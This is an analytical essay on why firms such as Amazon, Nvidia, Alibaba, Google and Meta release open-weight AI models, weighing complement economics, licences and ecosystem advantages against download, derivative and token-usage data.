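Demand has grown faster than in the example on at least one service, OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many developers' models. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* reports that between early January and mid-November 2026 the average price of a token there fell by 83%, while the number of paid tokens rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold. Models also improved a great deal in those months, and OpenRouter may have been winning customers from other services, so the lower price cannot account for all the growth. OpenRouter also did not separate open-weight from closed models. Its figures are consistent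 with the second and third steps of the example, in which cheaper models bring more use, but they don't show how much of the fall in price came from free release.

### What six firms sell beside their models

Besides Meta, six firms make a broad test of the argument because they sell such different things.

| Firm | Open-weight models | Product that could gain | Who else could collect the money |
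|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nemotron | GPUs and the software for them | Makers of rival chips |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Alibaba Cloud | Other clouds that host Qwen |
| Google | Gemma | Google Cloud, TPUs | Other clouds that host Gemma |
| Microsoft | Phi | Azure, Windows | Makers of phones and other computers |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | ChatGPT and the API, at best indirectly | Clouds that host gpt-oss |
| Amazon | Ergo | AWS, Trainium chips | Nvidia, when customers run Ergo themselves |

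Nvidia's models are the clearest example of a complement, because people need chips to run any model and most use Nvidia's. NVIDIA (2025) published training data and training software with its Nemotron 3 models, and anyone who uses those to train a model needs chips too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* makes the same point about Nemotron 4, planned for 2027. If the open approach succeeds, Nvidia's hardware and CUDA, its software for programming those chips, stay at the centre of the industry.

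Amazon's case is nearly as clear. On 1 December 2026 it released Ergo, a model for coding and for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights but uses only about 55 billion of them for each token. Amazon (2026) says it released the model because customers want to run models on their own hardware or train them on their own data. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, instead wrote that people were "sleeping on" the company's chip business, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). That business was on course for more than $25 billion a year by the second quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo*, though the figure also covers Graviton and Nitro, Amazon's general-purpose and networking chips.

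Alibaba and Google also have cloud businesses that could gain from releasing models openly. Microsoft does too, but its Phi models are small enough to run on a laptop or a phone, where Azure earns nothing from them. Phi might make Windows computers more attractive, but it also runs on other systems.

OpenAI does not fit the argument well because models are its main product. When Amazon began hosting the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its *OpenAI open weight models available today on AWS* claimed that the larger one offered twice the performance per dollar of OpenAI's comparable o4 model. That is a seller's claim, but a customer who believed it had a reason to use gpt-oss instead of paying OpenAI. OpenAI would lose less if those customers were about to leave for a free Chinese model anyway.

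### How far free release lowers the price

Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo on Bedrock. That is a tenth of the price of the closed models that outperform it, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo*. Most of that gap existed before Ergo, so the price supports the argument less than it appears to. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had already published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cost $1.58 per task on Amazon's coding test against $1.41 for Ergo. Amazon's release therefore reduced the cost of an open-weight model of this quality by about 11%. Ergo was also faster, taking 14.3 minutes per task against Kimi's 21.7.

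The price effect also depends on the difficulty of the work. Ergo completed 65.4% of the coding tasks in Amazon's test, which draws on work from Amazon's own businesses. Closed models from the previous generation did worse (55.3% for GPT-5.5 and 40.8% for Claude Opus 4.8), so their developers will find it hard to keep charging high prices for them. The current closed models did much better (85.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 80.8% for GPT-6 Astra). On the longest tasks, Ergo completed only 20.5% and Opus 5.5 completed 60.1%, so a company that needs those tasks done still has to pay for a closed model.

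Amazon ran these tests, and they may favor its own model. The independent firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi above Ergo, 46.6 points to 38, according to IBTimes Australia. If Kimi is the better model, Ergo's effect on prices is even smaller.

Gemma, Phi and gpt-oss can lower the price of simple work, but they barely compete with the best closed models. Their developers probably prefer that, because Google and OpenAI sell closed models that would lose customers to a strong free one, and Microsoft resells OpenAI's.

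### Who collects the money

Amazon tuned Ergo for its own chips, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). On Bedrock it generates more than 400 tokens a second using Trainium3, and up to 2,200 in a faster mode that Amazon is still testing. Customers who use it there pay Amazon for computing and increase the use of its chips.

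Customers who run Ergo themselves are likely to pay Nvidia. The most compressed version needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 processors, and the full version needs 16 GPUs, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Some of those customers will rent the processors from AWS, so Amazon will still get some of the money. Amazon also plans to sell Trainium chips to outside customers from late 2027, which would let it earn something from companies that avoid its cloud.

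Amazon restricts rival clouds' use of Ergo. Anyone may use it commercially, modify it and redistribute it, but a company that sells access to AI models and belongs to a group earning more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Amazon. In practice, this covers Microsoft, Google and most sizable hosting companies. In the worked example, such a rule would bring the firm closer to the 80% it needs.

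But the rule also weakens the effect on prices, because Spolsky's commodity price depends on many sellers offering the same thing. If few companies besides Amazon may host Ergo, competition between hosts cannot push its price down, and the price stays low only because customers can use Kimi or another free model instead. Tighter control over who may sell a model makes it more like an ordinary cheap product, which may suit Amazon but is a different strategy from making models a commodity.

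Alibaba has less control over who earns money from Qwen. TradingPedia's *Nvidia Expands Open-Source AI Lineup With Next-Generation Nemotron Models* (2025) reports that Airbnb has said it uses Qwen. Amazon sells access to Qwen models on Bedrock. When an American company uses Qwen on an American cloud, it pays that cloud's provider. Alibaba is much more likely to profit in China and in other countries where customers already consider its cloud.

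Google and OpenAI also face the problem that Amazon can host their open-weight models and get paid for the computing. In December 2025 Amazon added 18 open-weight models to Bedrock at once, including three sizes of Gemma and two new gpt-oss models, according to ASCII.jp's *3強LLMの時代、Amazon BedrockはなぜマニアックなAIの品揃えにこだわるのか？* (2025). However, releasing gpt-oss did get OpenAI's name in front of Amazon's customers. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still tied its closed models to Azure at the time, so the free models were the first from OpenAI that AWS customers could use through Amazon.

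Of these six firms, Nvidia loses the least by giving away a model. It earns money on Nemotron whichever cloud hosts the model, as long as the cloud uses Nvidia chips, and it also sells chips to people who run Qwen, Kimi or Ergo. Gwern compares the ideal position to that of an arms dealer with many customers on every side, and Nvidia comes closest to it. Its main risk is that Google, Amazon and Chinese chip makers persuade developers to use their processors instead.

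### Whether the gain covers the cost

None of the six firms has published the revenue from its open-weight models, so outsiders cannot check whether the models pay for themselves, though they can check a cloud firm's growth. Amazon has not disclosed what Ergo cost. It built the model in about six months, after a reorganisation that put its AI, chip and quantum computing teams in one group, according to Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*. Wei Sun, chief analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, told CNBC that open models may bring work to a company's cloud and hardware, but that lasting commercial use and revenue are still uncertain.

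Nvidia is making the biggest bet on open models. By November 2026 it had committed more than $100 billion over five years to data-centre and cloud capacity of its own, according to Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*, and it expected to use an increasing share of that capacity to train open models. Nvidia has not said how large the share is, so the total is only an upper limit on what the models might cost. Some of the capacity would also be useful for designing chips and software.

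Google and OpenAI publish only some of their models because they would lose fees by publishing the rest. Publishing Gemini would give Google's rivals the model that protects its search business, so Google gives away Gemma instead. OpenAI kept its GPT models closed when it published gpt-oss, and Alibaba has also kept some of its largest Qwen models closed.

Amazon also has money to lose, though less obviously, because a free model as good as Claude would reduce both its resale fees on Bedrock and the value of its stake in Anthropic. Ergo's lower scores limit that loss, but they also limit the gain from releasing it, because the customers who spend most on difficult coding are the least likely to switch.

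### Why not wait for someone else's model?

Amazon and Nvidia trained their own models even though both already benefited from free models that other firms had paid to train, so the free-rider objection cannot be decisive. By late 2026, Amazon's customers could use models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI on Bedrock, and Nvidia was benefiting even more from other firms' free models.

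A firm that trains its own model can choose the model's size and which chips it suits, which helps when the firm is trying to sell an unfamiliar processor. Amazon used Trainium chips in the later stages of Ergo's training and launched the model together with a new chip system. But a cloud provider can also adapt other firms' weights to its chips after release, and Amazon says it will do so for more of the models on Bedrock. Controlling the model's design therefore mainly saves time.

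A better reason to release a model is to secure the supply of future open models. Amazon could keep hosting an existing Qwen model whatever Alibaba decided, but customers who build on a family of models soon need the next one. By December 2025 the press was reporting that Meta might move towards closed models. Gwern points out a more basic problem, that when any layer is commoditized, suppliers who make no profit may not be able to pay for new development. Kari Briski, who runs Nvidia's generative AI software for businesses, said the company wanted to provide a "model that people can depend on", and a year later she called open models a long-term commitment.

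A promise like hers has value only if the firm keeps paying for new models. Losing the supply of open models is also less of a worry when there are many suppliers, because Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Google and Mistral would all have to stop publishing. A firm can also secure supply without training models on its own. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, helped fund EleutherAI, a research group that was trying to reproduce GPT-3. Nvidia has brought Mistral, Perplexity and others into a coalition to develop Nemotron 4.

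The strongest reply is that American customers may not be able to rely on Chinese models. Those models produced 73% of the tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 3 December 2026, and American ones 19%, according to Five Badgers tracker figures reported by UA.News. Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) describes a November report in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended restricting new uses of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive systems unless independent evaluators have checked the safeguards. StartupCafe's *Amazon lansează un model AI cu parametri deschişi*, which relays CNBC's report on Ergo, adds that the US Commerce Department had considered putting some Chinese developers on a trade restriction list, which would require American companies to get a licence to use their models. Many US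 states and public bodies already ban them.

If Congress or the Commerce Department acts, some American customers could lose access to the best free models, and Amazon would be unable to sell them hosting for those models. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on general AI, says customers are asking for American models because of this risk. He is promoting a product, but the policy proposals are public and the bans already exist.

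The argument still does not explain why Amazon had to be the American firm that paid. Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all released open-weight models before it. Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chip division, told Reuters that no American company "with the reputation of Amazon" was providing one, as quoted in CNA's *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference*. Taken literally, that is wrong, since Google's reputation is hardly smaller, but it is more convincing as a claim about coding ability. In Amazon's own coding test, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 28.1% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 4.1%. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, Muse Spark Open scored 86.3, about the same as Ergo's 86.2. Amazon filled a gap in open American coding models, but one of the firms already releasing open-weight models could have filled it later at no cost to Amazon.

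Some customers want open weights for reasons other than price. According to *アマゾンの新AIモデル「Ergo」、オープンウェイトで中国勢に挑む*, HeadTopics' summary of a WIRED article, DeSantis says they worry about being locked in to one supplier and about giving their data to an AI company that may one day compete with them. A bank that refuses to send its code to Anthropic might run Ergo on rented AWS machines. Amazon would earn new revenue from that bank even if Ergo had not lowered any prices. But Kimi would serve the same purpose if the bank trusted it.

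### Other reasons to publish

Firms may also release weights to attract researchers, improve their reputation, influence lawmakers, or because their models are too weak to sell. Spolsky's remark about Netscape shows how hard it is to rule out such motives, since a manager can describe as strategy something the programmers simply wanted to do. Gwern dismisses "it's good PR" as an explanation that nobody can disprove. That is fair when PR is the only explanation offered, but each motive implies slightly different behaviour.

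| Main motive | What the firm would be likely to do |
|---|---|
| Selling a complement | Tune the model for its own product, limit rival sellers, and keep publishing after it catches up with the best closed models |
| Hiring | Publish methods and research papers with modest models, and care little where people run them |
| Reputation | Publish models that rank highly, and hold back weak ones |
| Lobbying | Time releases to policy disputes, and spend less once governments have settled the rules |
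| Weakness | Publish until customers would pay for the model, then close it |

Amazon's behaviour fits the complement argument best, because it makes rival clouds ask permission, which a firm seeking only admiration would have no reason to do. Microsoft's small Phi models look more like inexpensive research, and the benefit to hiring could be enough to explain their release. OpenAI attached no rule against rival hosts to gpt-oss and had no cloud of its own to protect, so its main motive was probably reputation or a wish to give developers an American alternative to DeepSeek and Qwen.

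Nvidia could plausibly be releasing models to help its lobbying. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has urged Congress and President Trump to support American developers of open-weight models, and in July 2026 he backed an open letter against restrictions on them. A firm can make that case more easily if it publishes models itself. But Nvidia also sells the chips those models run on, so it has both political and commercial reasons to support them, and Huang's lobbying doesn't show which matter more. Nemotron 3 Ultra's very low coding score is weak evidence that reputation is not the main motive.

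For Amazon, the hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that it publishes its models because they lag behind competitors'. Its Nova models never ranked near the top, and DeSantis admitted that the company had gone quiet while it retooled. A firm that is behind gives up almost no fees by publishing, which also makes the complement argument easier to satisfy, so both explanations predict the same behaviour until the firm catches up. DeSantis has promised more models, and a future one may match the best that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. If Amazon publishes the weights of that model too, weakness will no longer explain its releases.

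## What an ecosystem advantage consists of

Cheap models can raise a cloud or chip firm's sales whoever made them. An ecosystem advantage is a stronger claim. It means that the releasing firm gains, and goes on gaining, because other people build on its own model. People who argue for open release often run together three results:

- **Wide use.** Many people download the model and run it.
- **Reusable improvement.** Outsiders fix, extend or study the model, and the firm puts their work into its own products.
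- **A protected position.** Users or suppliers would lose something by moving to a rival's model, and the firm profits from their staying.

Wide use alone gives a firm little advantage. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, people downloaded a small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 about 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026, years after its release. It turns passages of text into lists of numbers so that search software can find similar passages. A company that replaces it has to convert all its stored documents again, so the model has a switching cost. But it is free, and its users have no reason to pay its publisher. Improvements that a firm can reuse are worth more, though they give it an edge only if it can use them sooner or more cheaply than its rivals can.

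### How much work it takes to change models

Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to replace the model behind a product that handles 5.3 million chats a month because Anthropic was retiring Claude 3 Haiku. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company chose among eleven candidates. The prompts written for Claude worked surprisingly well on other models. But the two gpt-oss models could not reliably produce the required output format, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had similar trouble until the engineers added a few examples to the prompt. Rewriting the prompt for another candidate, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, brought no clear improvement.

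Most of the work was checking answers. Three assessors graded 146 of them by hand, and the team used those grades to estimate how reliable an automatic grader was on the rest. Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the product because it cost less than Claude 3 Haiku and scored about 10 percentage points higher on Verint's own questions, though with a wide margin of error. Alibaba earns nothing from this unless Verint runs the model on Alibaba's cloud.

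The task was fairly easy because the model only has to answer from documents it receives with each question. Other applications break more easily when the model changes. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes Tursio, a search application for businesses, whose prompts failed on successive versions of OpenAI's GPT models. Its developers had to adapt the prompts and build a set of tests for later changes, even though they stayed with OpenAI. This work ties customers to a supplier less than it appears to, because a company that must retest its product for the supplier's next model can test a rival's at the same time. Verint expects to do this about once a year.

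A firm that publishes weights could try to turn wide use into a protected position by six routes.

| Route | Could a user swap in another firm's weights? | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tools | Yes, the common tools run most firms' models | Change a setting and retest |
| Compatible formats and hardware | Usually, unless the new model needs different chips | Convert the file, perhaps tune it for the chip |
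| Derivatives | Yes, but without the fine-tuning | Repeat the fine-tuning on the same data and retest |
| Hiring | Yes, because staff can apply their skills to other models | Little |
| Standards | Yes, if rivals may follow the standard | Little |
| Services only the releaser sells | Yes, but the user may lose the service | Find or build a substitute |

Shared tools mostly make it easier to switch from one publisher's models to another's. A programmer wrote llama.cpp in 2023 to run Meta's first LLaMA model on a laptop, and it now runs models from Alibaba, Google and many others. New models work on vLLM, a widely used program for running models on servers, on the day they are released, according to the PyTorch Foundation, which hosts the project and so has an interest in praising it. theCUBE Research argues that open weights shift dependence on a supplier to formats, software for running models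 and tuning for particular chips. A company that has built its systems around Nvidia's CUDA would struggle to leave Nvidia, but it could switch from Nvidia's Nemotron models to Alibaba's Qwen on the same machines. This dependence therefore helps a model's publisher only if the publisher also sells the chips.

Derivatives tie users more closely to a model, because changes made to Llama's weights do not work on Qwen's. A company that switches models can still reuse its training examples.

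Hiring can also help rivals, because employees may leave to compete with the firm. Joe Spisak, who managed the Llama product at Meta, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *Meta's Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B* that a small team trained the first LLaMA largely at night, alongside other research. Members of that team left to found Mistral, which competes with Meta. Rivals can benefit from a firm's standards too. Several developers copied the design of Llama's network, so tools built for Llama could also run their models. A firm profits from a standard mainly when it can change the rules, charge for access or exclude others.

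That leaves services only the releaser sells, the route that worked best for Google with Android.

### Android and the app store

In 2005 Google bought the company that created Android, an operating system for phones. Google publishes the source code of each new version, and anyone may change it to make a separate version, called a fork. In July 2018 about 80% of smart mobile devices ran Android, according to a European Commission figure cited in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026).

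Android's published code covers only the basic functions of a phone. Google did not publish its own apps, including the Play Store, or some of the programming interfaces that app makers use. A phone maker that wanted the Play Store also had to install Google Search and Chrome, and promise not to sell devices running versions of Android that Google had not approved. Google separately shared advertising revenue with phone makers and network operators that agreed not to install a rival search service on a specified range of devices.

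Android's code was free to modify, but a phone maker that sold even one phone running an unapproved fork risked losing access to the Play Store for all its other phones. Google made its money from search advertising on the phones.

The Commission fined Google for these restrictions in 2018. A lower court struck out the part of the decision about revenue sharing and set the fine at €4.125 billion. Google lost its final appeal in July 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *the Court of Justice upholds Google's fine of around €4.1 billion*, 2026). The judges accepted that the ban on unapproved versions was liable to limit the market for forks and so strengthen Google's dominance in search. The strongest ecosystem advantage any large firm has built on open code therefore depended partly on contracts that broke European competition law, though a smaller firm might have been free to use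 the same terms.

Open model weights have no equivalent of Android's Play Store. A company that downloads Gemma has what it needs to run the model and can replace it with Qwen without asking Google. Amazon's licence for Ergo comes closer, since large rival clouds need Amazon's agreement to sell access to the model, but users can still switch to another model. To copy Android, a developer would have to offer something that users of its model need and cannot get elsewhere, such as a store of business tools that work only with that model.

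### TensorFlow and PyTorch

Google was less successful with TensorFlow, a framework (software for building and training models) that it published in 2015. Facebook (now Meta) released PyTorch two years later, and researchers moved to it in large numbers. Yue and Nagle (2025) report in *Igniting Innovation* that almost 70% of machine-learning papers that come with code use PyTorch. Meta (2025) gives a figure of 70% for research and says that 63% of models in training use PyTorch.

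Yue and Nagle attribute PyTorch's success to ease of use and strong supporting tools. How the project was managed probably helped too. In interviews for *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024), contributors described PyTorch's maintainers as friendly and their dealings with TensorFlow's maintainers as transactional. One said Facebook's role in PyTorch was hard to notice, while Google's role in TensorFlow was obvious.

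Google kept control of TensorFlow's direction, but researchers still moved to PyTorch, a better framework they could get free. They had to rewrite their code to do so, which is usually more work than Verint's change of model. Google then had to follow them, and all its contributions to PyTorch were to make it work with Google's own TPU chips.

Meta controlled PyTorch until 2022. Its staff wrote about 71% of the code changes, and only Meta employees could give final approval. Yue and Nagle distinguish access rights, the freedom to use and alter a technology, from control rights, the power to decide its future. PyTorch's users had full access rights from early on, but a chip maker that spent money on PyTorch support risked Meta later dropping that support.

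In September 2022 Meta transferred PyTorch to a new foundation within the non-profit Linux Foundation. The new foundation's governing board included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Yue and Nagle tracked 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023 and found that participation by outside companies rose by about 25% after the change and stayed higher, while Meta's rose briefly and then fell. All of the lasting outside increase came from chip makers. Application developers and cloud providers, which could keep using the code regardless of who ran the project, did not change their behaviour.

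Yue and Nagle have no control group unaffected by the handover, so they compare chip makers with other firms and then with contributors to TensorFlow. Some large companies also knew of the plan months in advance. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, although the foundation had no part in the analysis. Still, the increase was confined to the firms with the most to fear from Meta's control, which is good evidence that this fear had been holding them back.

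Meta gained a lot from PyTorch without selling it. Spisak describes how outside researchers published new image-recognition models in PyTorch, which Meta could easily test internally and use in its work on harmful posts. Meta benefited from such reusable improvements for years, but competitors could use the same research and framework. The PyTorch Foundation now manages PyTorch's code repository and website, according to *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024), though the technical leadership stayed the same. Meta promised in *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) to keep PyTorch as its main framework, so it still benefits from other firms' contributions while paying for a smaller share of the work.

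A publisher gets less back from releasing weights than from releasing code. When an Nvidia engineer improves PyTorch, the change goes into the shared code and Meta gets it along with everyone else. When a hospital fine-tunes Llama, the result is a separate file that Meta cannot simply add to its next model. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) found that Meta built Llama with minimal outside collaboration before release. Meta mostly gets back knowledge, much of it public, such as better training methods, reports of failures and advice on how people speak French in Cameroon.

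Meta keeps control rights over the next version of Llama, which could discourage outsiders from investing heavily in Llama, just as Meta's control of PyTorch seems to have discouraged chip makers.

### What a licence can control

A developer can also try to keep control through its licence. Llama 4's terms, as *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) summarises them, are much stricter than those of Apache 2.0, the licence OpenAI chose for gpt-oss.

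| | Llama 4 | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Most people, but companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission, and the licence for models that handle images excludes people and firms based in the EU | Anyone |
| Forbidden uses | Meta sets a list | None |
| Duties when passing the model on | Include the agreement and display "Built with Llama" | Include the original notices and record changes |
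| Name of a published derivative | Must begin with "Llama" | Free choice |
| Training another model on its outputs | Allowed, but the new model's name must begin with "Llama" if its makers distribute it | Allowed without that condition |

According to *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025), Apache 2.0 also grants users rights to the relevant patents, which reduces the risk that the publisher will sue them later.

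Llama's naming rules give Meta publicity, but neither they nor the user limit makes it hard for a company to leave, since it can avoid these conditions by choosing another model.

Meta has also had to choose between control and wide use. With Llama 3.1 in 2024, it began letting people use the model's outputs to train other models. Spisak says the decision took many meetings with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and that Meta wanted as many people as possible to build on Llama. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined 500 leading open-weight models and found that 61.4% had permissive licences, including 223 models under Apache 2.0. A developer with strict terms has to compete with these permissively licensed models.

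The strict terms may also be hard to enforce. Courts have not settled whether copyright covers a model's weights, and they may decide that it does not, because copyright protects works that people create and a computer calculates the weights. Meta could still rely on its licence as a contract with the companies that accepted it, but it would have a weaker case against somebody who got a copy from a third party.

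In practice, licence terms often get lost as people modify models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared models on Hugging Face with the models they derive from, and found that licences tend to drift from restrictive and commercial ones, such as Llama's and Gemma's, towards permissive ones. Google requires anyone passing on a Gemma derivative to include its agreement, so some of these changes probably breach the original terms.

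### Who gained from LLaMA's release

Meta released the first LLaMA to researchers on 24 February 2023, for non-commercial use. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) tested whether the release led outsiders to do more research. The study followed 11,212 users of GitHub, the main site for sharing code. About 6,400 had contributed to code for published papers on language models, and the other 4,800 or so had worked on popular projects unrelated to AI. Habibi excluded Meta's employees and compared each person's weekly activity over 21 weeks with their own average before the release.

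Activity among the language-model researchers dropped in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out LLaMA instead of working on their own projects. It then climbed for several weeks and levelled off. The estimated increase relative to the other programmers is between 40% and 140%, depending on the method and period.

The percentages overstate the extra work, because going from one contribution a week to three counts as a 200% rise. In raw numbers, the increase was a little under one contribution per researcher per week.

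It is also uncertain how much of the rise LLaMA caused. Researchers' activity was already growing faster than the other group's before the release, though the estimate barely changes when Habibi allows each group its own steady trend. OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March, less than three weeks after LLaMA, but the increase was smaller and still clear when Habibi ended the comparison before that date. Excitement over ChatGPT, which had come out three months before LLaMA, remains a possible cause of some of the rise, because it would have affected language-model researchers much more than programmers outside AI. Habibi has no record of who used LLaMA and does not claim to measure its exact effect.

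If LLaMA did cause a good part of the rise, the benefit was probably widely shared. Contributions to public projects increased clearly only among academics, and anyone could use that work, including Google and OpenAI. Researchers in companies also became more active overall, but their public contributions did not clearly rise, so much of their extra work may have stayed in private projects that Meta could not see. Meta did have an advantage in using the public work, because methods tested on LLaMA needed little change for Meta's own models. Spisak's reason for not worrying about competitors using Llama was Meta's speed, which open release did not create.

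Habibi also presents an economic model in which a firm can profit from publishing even when rivals benefit. The firm gives up fees it could have charged, but the technology improves faster, which is worth more to a firm with many products that use it. Small firms have too few such products to make up for the lost fees. A firm that owned nearly all such products would have enough resources of its own that outside help would matter little. Firms in between are the most likely to publish. This is a plausible account of Meta's situation in 2023, and it does not depend on Meta having a protected position.

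Habibi's data on 86 models fit this account, though the data are only correlational. Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 20 percentage points more likely to publish a model's weights than other for-profit developers with models of similar quality. Developers were 10 or 11 percentage points less likely to publish a model for every 10 points by which it beat the best open one on MMLU, a 100-point test of general knowledge. A firm that publishes for these reasons is therefore likely to stop if its models get far enough ahead of the best open ones.

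## What downloads, derivatives and revenue show

If open release builds an ecosystem advantage, people should keep building on a firm's model after rivals publish better ones, and the firm should earn more as a result. Downloads and derivatives give a fair picture of how much people build on a model, but the effect on earnings is harder to see. Every public count has flaws, and some of the most quoted ones differ by a factor of about three.

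### What each count leaves out

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a computer requests a model's files from its servers. Nathan Lambert calls this "a very noisy metric" but thinks it is the best one available (*8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Interconnects). Automated software makes many of the requests. For example, vLLM's automatic tests fetch OPT-125M, a small Meta model that hardly anybody uses (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence*). Small models also get far more downloads than large ones, because they need little computing power and programmers load them in tests. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a model with 1.5 billion weights routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion.

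Download counts underestimate use in large deployments. A bank that downloads a model once and uses that copy to answer a million customers adds one download. Hugging Face's count also misses the use of copies that cloud companies keep and downloads from ModelScope, Alibaba's equivalent site, which is available to Chinese users.

Several of Longpre's co-authors work at Hugging Face, and the team used its internal logs to count at most one download per user per day. They excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. In many comparisons they also counted only downloads of models less than a year old, because they attributed most of the traffic to older models to outdated software. This removes a lot of noise, but it also removes people who kept using an old model, so the filtered figures are a good measure of which models are popular and a poor one of whether users stay.

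Derivatives take some effort to make, so they are a better sign than downloads that people are building on a model. Hugging Face identifies them through a tag in which the uploader names the parent model. The count misses fine-tuned models that companies keep private, and it includes many repackaged copies and some junk. Lambert and Brand exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads, as well as copies that uploaders have only converted to run on personal computers. Some spam still got through, and they attribute most of a jump in Qwen's share in June 2024 to it. This undermines their statement that Qwen became the most popular base model as early as that month.

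Tokens on OpenRouter measure use more directly, since the service records which model answers each request, but OpenRouter is a single marketplace. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because its range of users and models is limited and its figures favour models unavailable through other APIs. The research firm YipitData describes OpenRouter's users as probably price-sensitive, and found that they moved to cheap models much faster than other customers. Lambert and Brand do use OpenRouter's data, and report that it follows the same trend as downloads.

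### How Qwen overtook Llama

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 text-generating models released since ChatGPT. They exclude image generators and small search models such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which would otherwise dominate the totals. Their download figures run from November 2023 to March 2026.

Meta's Llama led in total downloads until September 2025, when Qwen passed it with 325.4 million to Llama's 323.7 million. Over the next six months, Qwen gained about 617 million downloads and Llama about 152 million, bringing their totals to 942.1 million and 476.0 million by March 2026.

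The exact month when Qwen took the lead is uncertain. Up to July 2025, Lambert and Brand used figures from Hugging Face with abnormal spikes removed. From August, they added figures from their own daily scraper without that filter. Qwen took the lead soon after this change, by about half a percent. The gap in March 2026 is far too large for the change of method to explain, though some of it may be automated traffic that the earlier filter would have caught.

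Much of Qwen's lead comes from very small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights had 32.9 million downloads, as many as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Qwen has 44% of the downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, but DeepSeek leads among models with more than 250 billion, with 47%. This matters commercially because tiny models bring a cloud provider little business.

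Shares of new derivatives shifted even more sharply than downloads did. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, but the 69% covers only that month, when Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Lambert and Brand describe Qwen's share as steadier from May 2025 onwards, at 40% or more and growing slowly.

Llama was the most prominent open model family on OpenRouter in January 2025, with 37.4% of the tokens that open models produced. By August, no Llama model was among the ten most used open models. OpenRouter supplied data only on each month's top ten, so the August figures don't show how much Llama was still used, though some people were surely still using it.

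Lambert's explanation is that the Chinese models had been the best open ones for more than a year. The strongest Chinese open model passed the strongest American one in December 2024 on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The gap in quality was much smaller than the later gap in adoption. Lambert and Brand think this makes sense because people who want an open model tend to pick the best one. If they are right, a slightly better rival can attract most new users, which would be hard to explain if switching costs were high. This reasoning does not apply to companies that have already fine-tuned Llama.

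### Why the published totals disagree

Much larger figures for Qwen appeared in August 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's open-weight models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months and repeated Alibaba's claim that developers had made more than 300,000 derivatives. In the same week, a Hugging Face report on open models counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, as quoted by Constellation Research. In March, Hugging Face had given two other figures, more than 113,000 and more than 200,000.

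| Figure for Qwen | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 942 million downloads | Language models on Hugging Face, November 2023 to March 2026 |
| Over 3 billion downloads | Alibaba's open-weight models of all kinds, six months to August 2026 |
| Over 113,000 derivatives | Derivatives of the Qwen family on Hugging Face, March 2026 |
| Over 200,000 derivatives | Every model on Hugging Face with a Qwen tag, March 2026 |
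| 151,448 derivatives | Derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, August 2026 |
| Over 300,000 derivatives | Alibaba's own total, August 2026 |

Growth alone cannot explain the gap between the two download figures. Three billion in six months is 500 million a month, but Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million for Qwen in February 2026, its best month until then. They also list the ten most downloaded models in each size class, and the 27 Qwen models on those lists had about 1.3 billion downloads in total from their release to late May. The larger figure must include many downloads that they leave out. These are most likely downloads of search models similar to all-MiniLM, because Alibaba publishes such models too and automated systems fetch them constantly. The larger figure may also include downloads from other sites.

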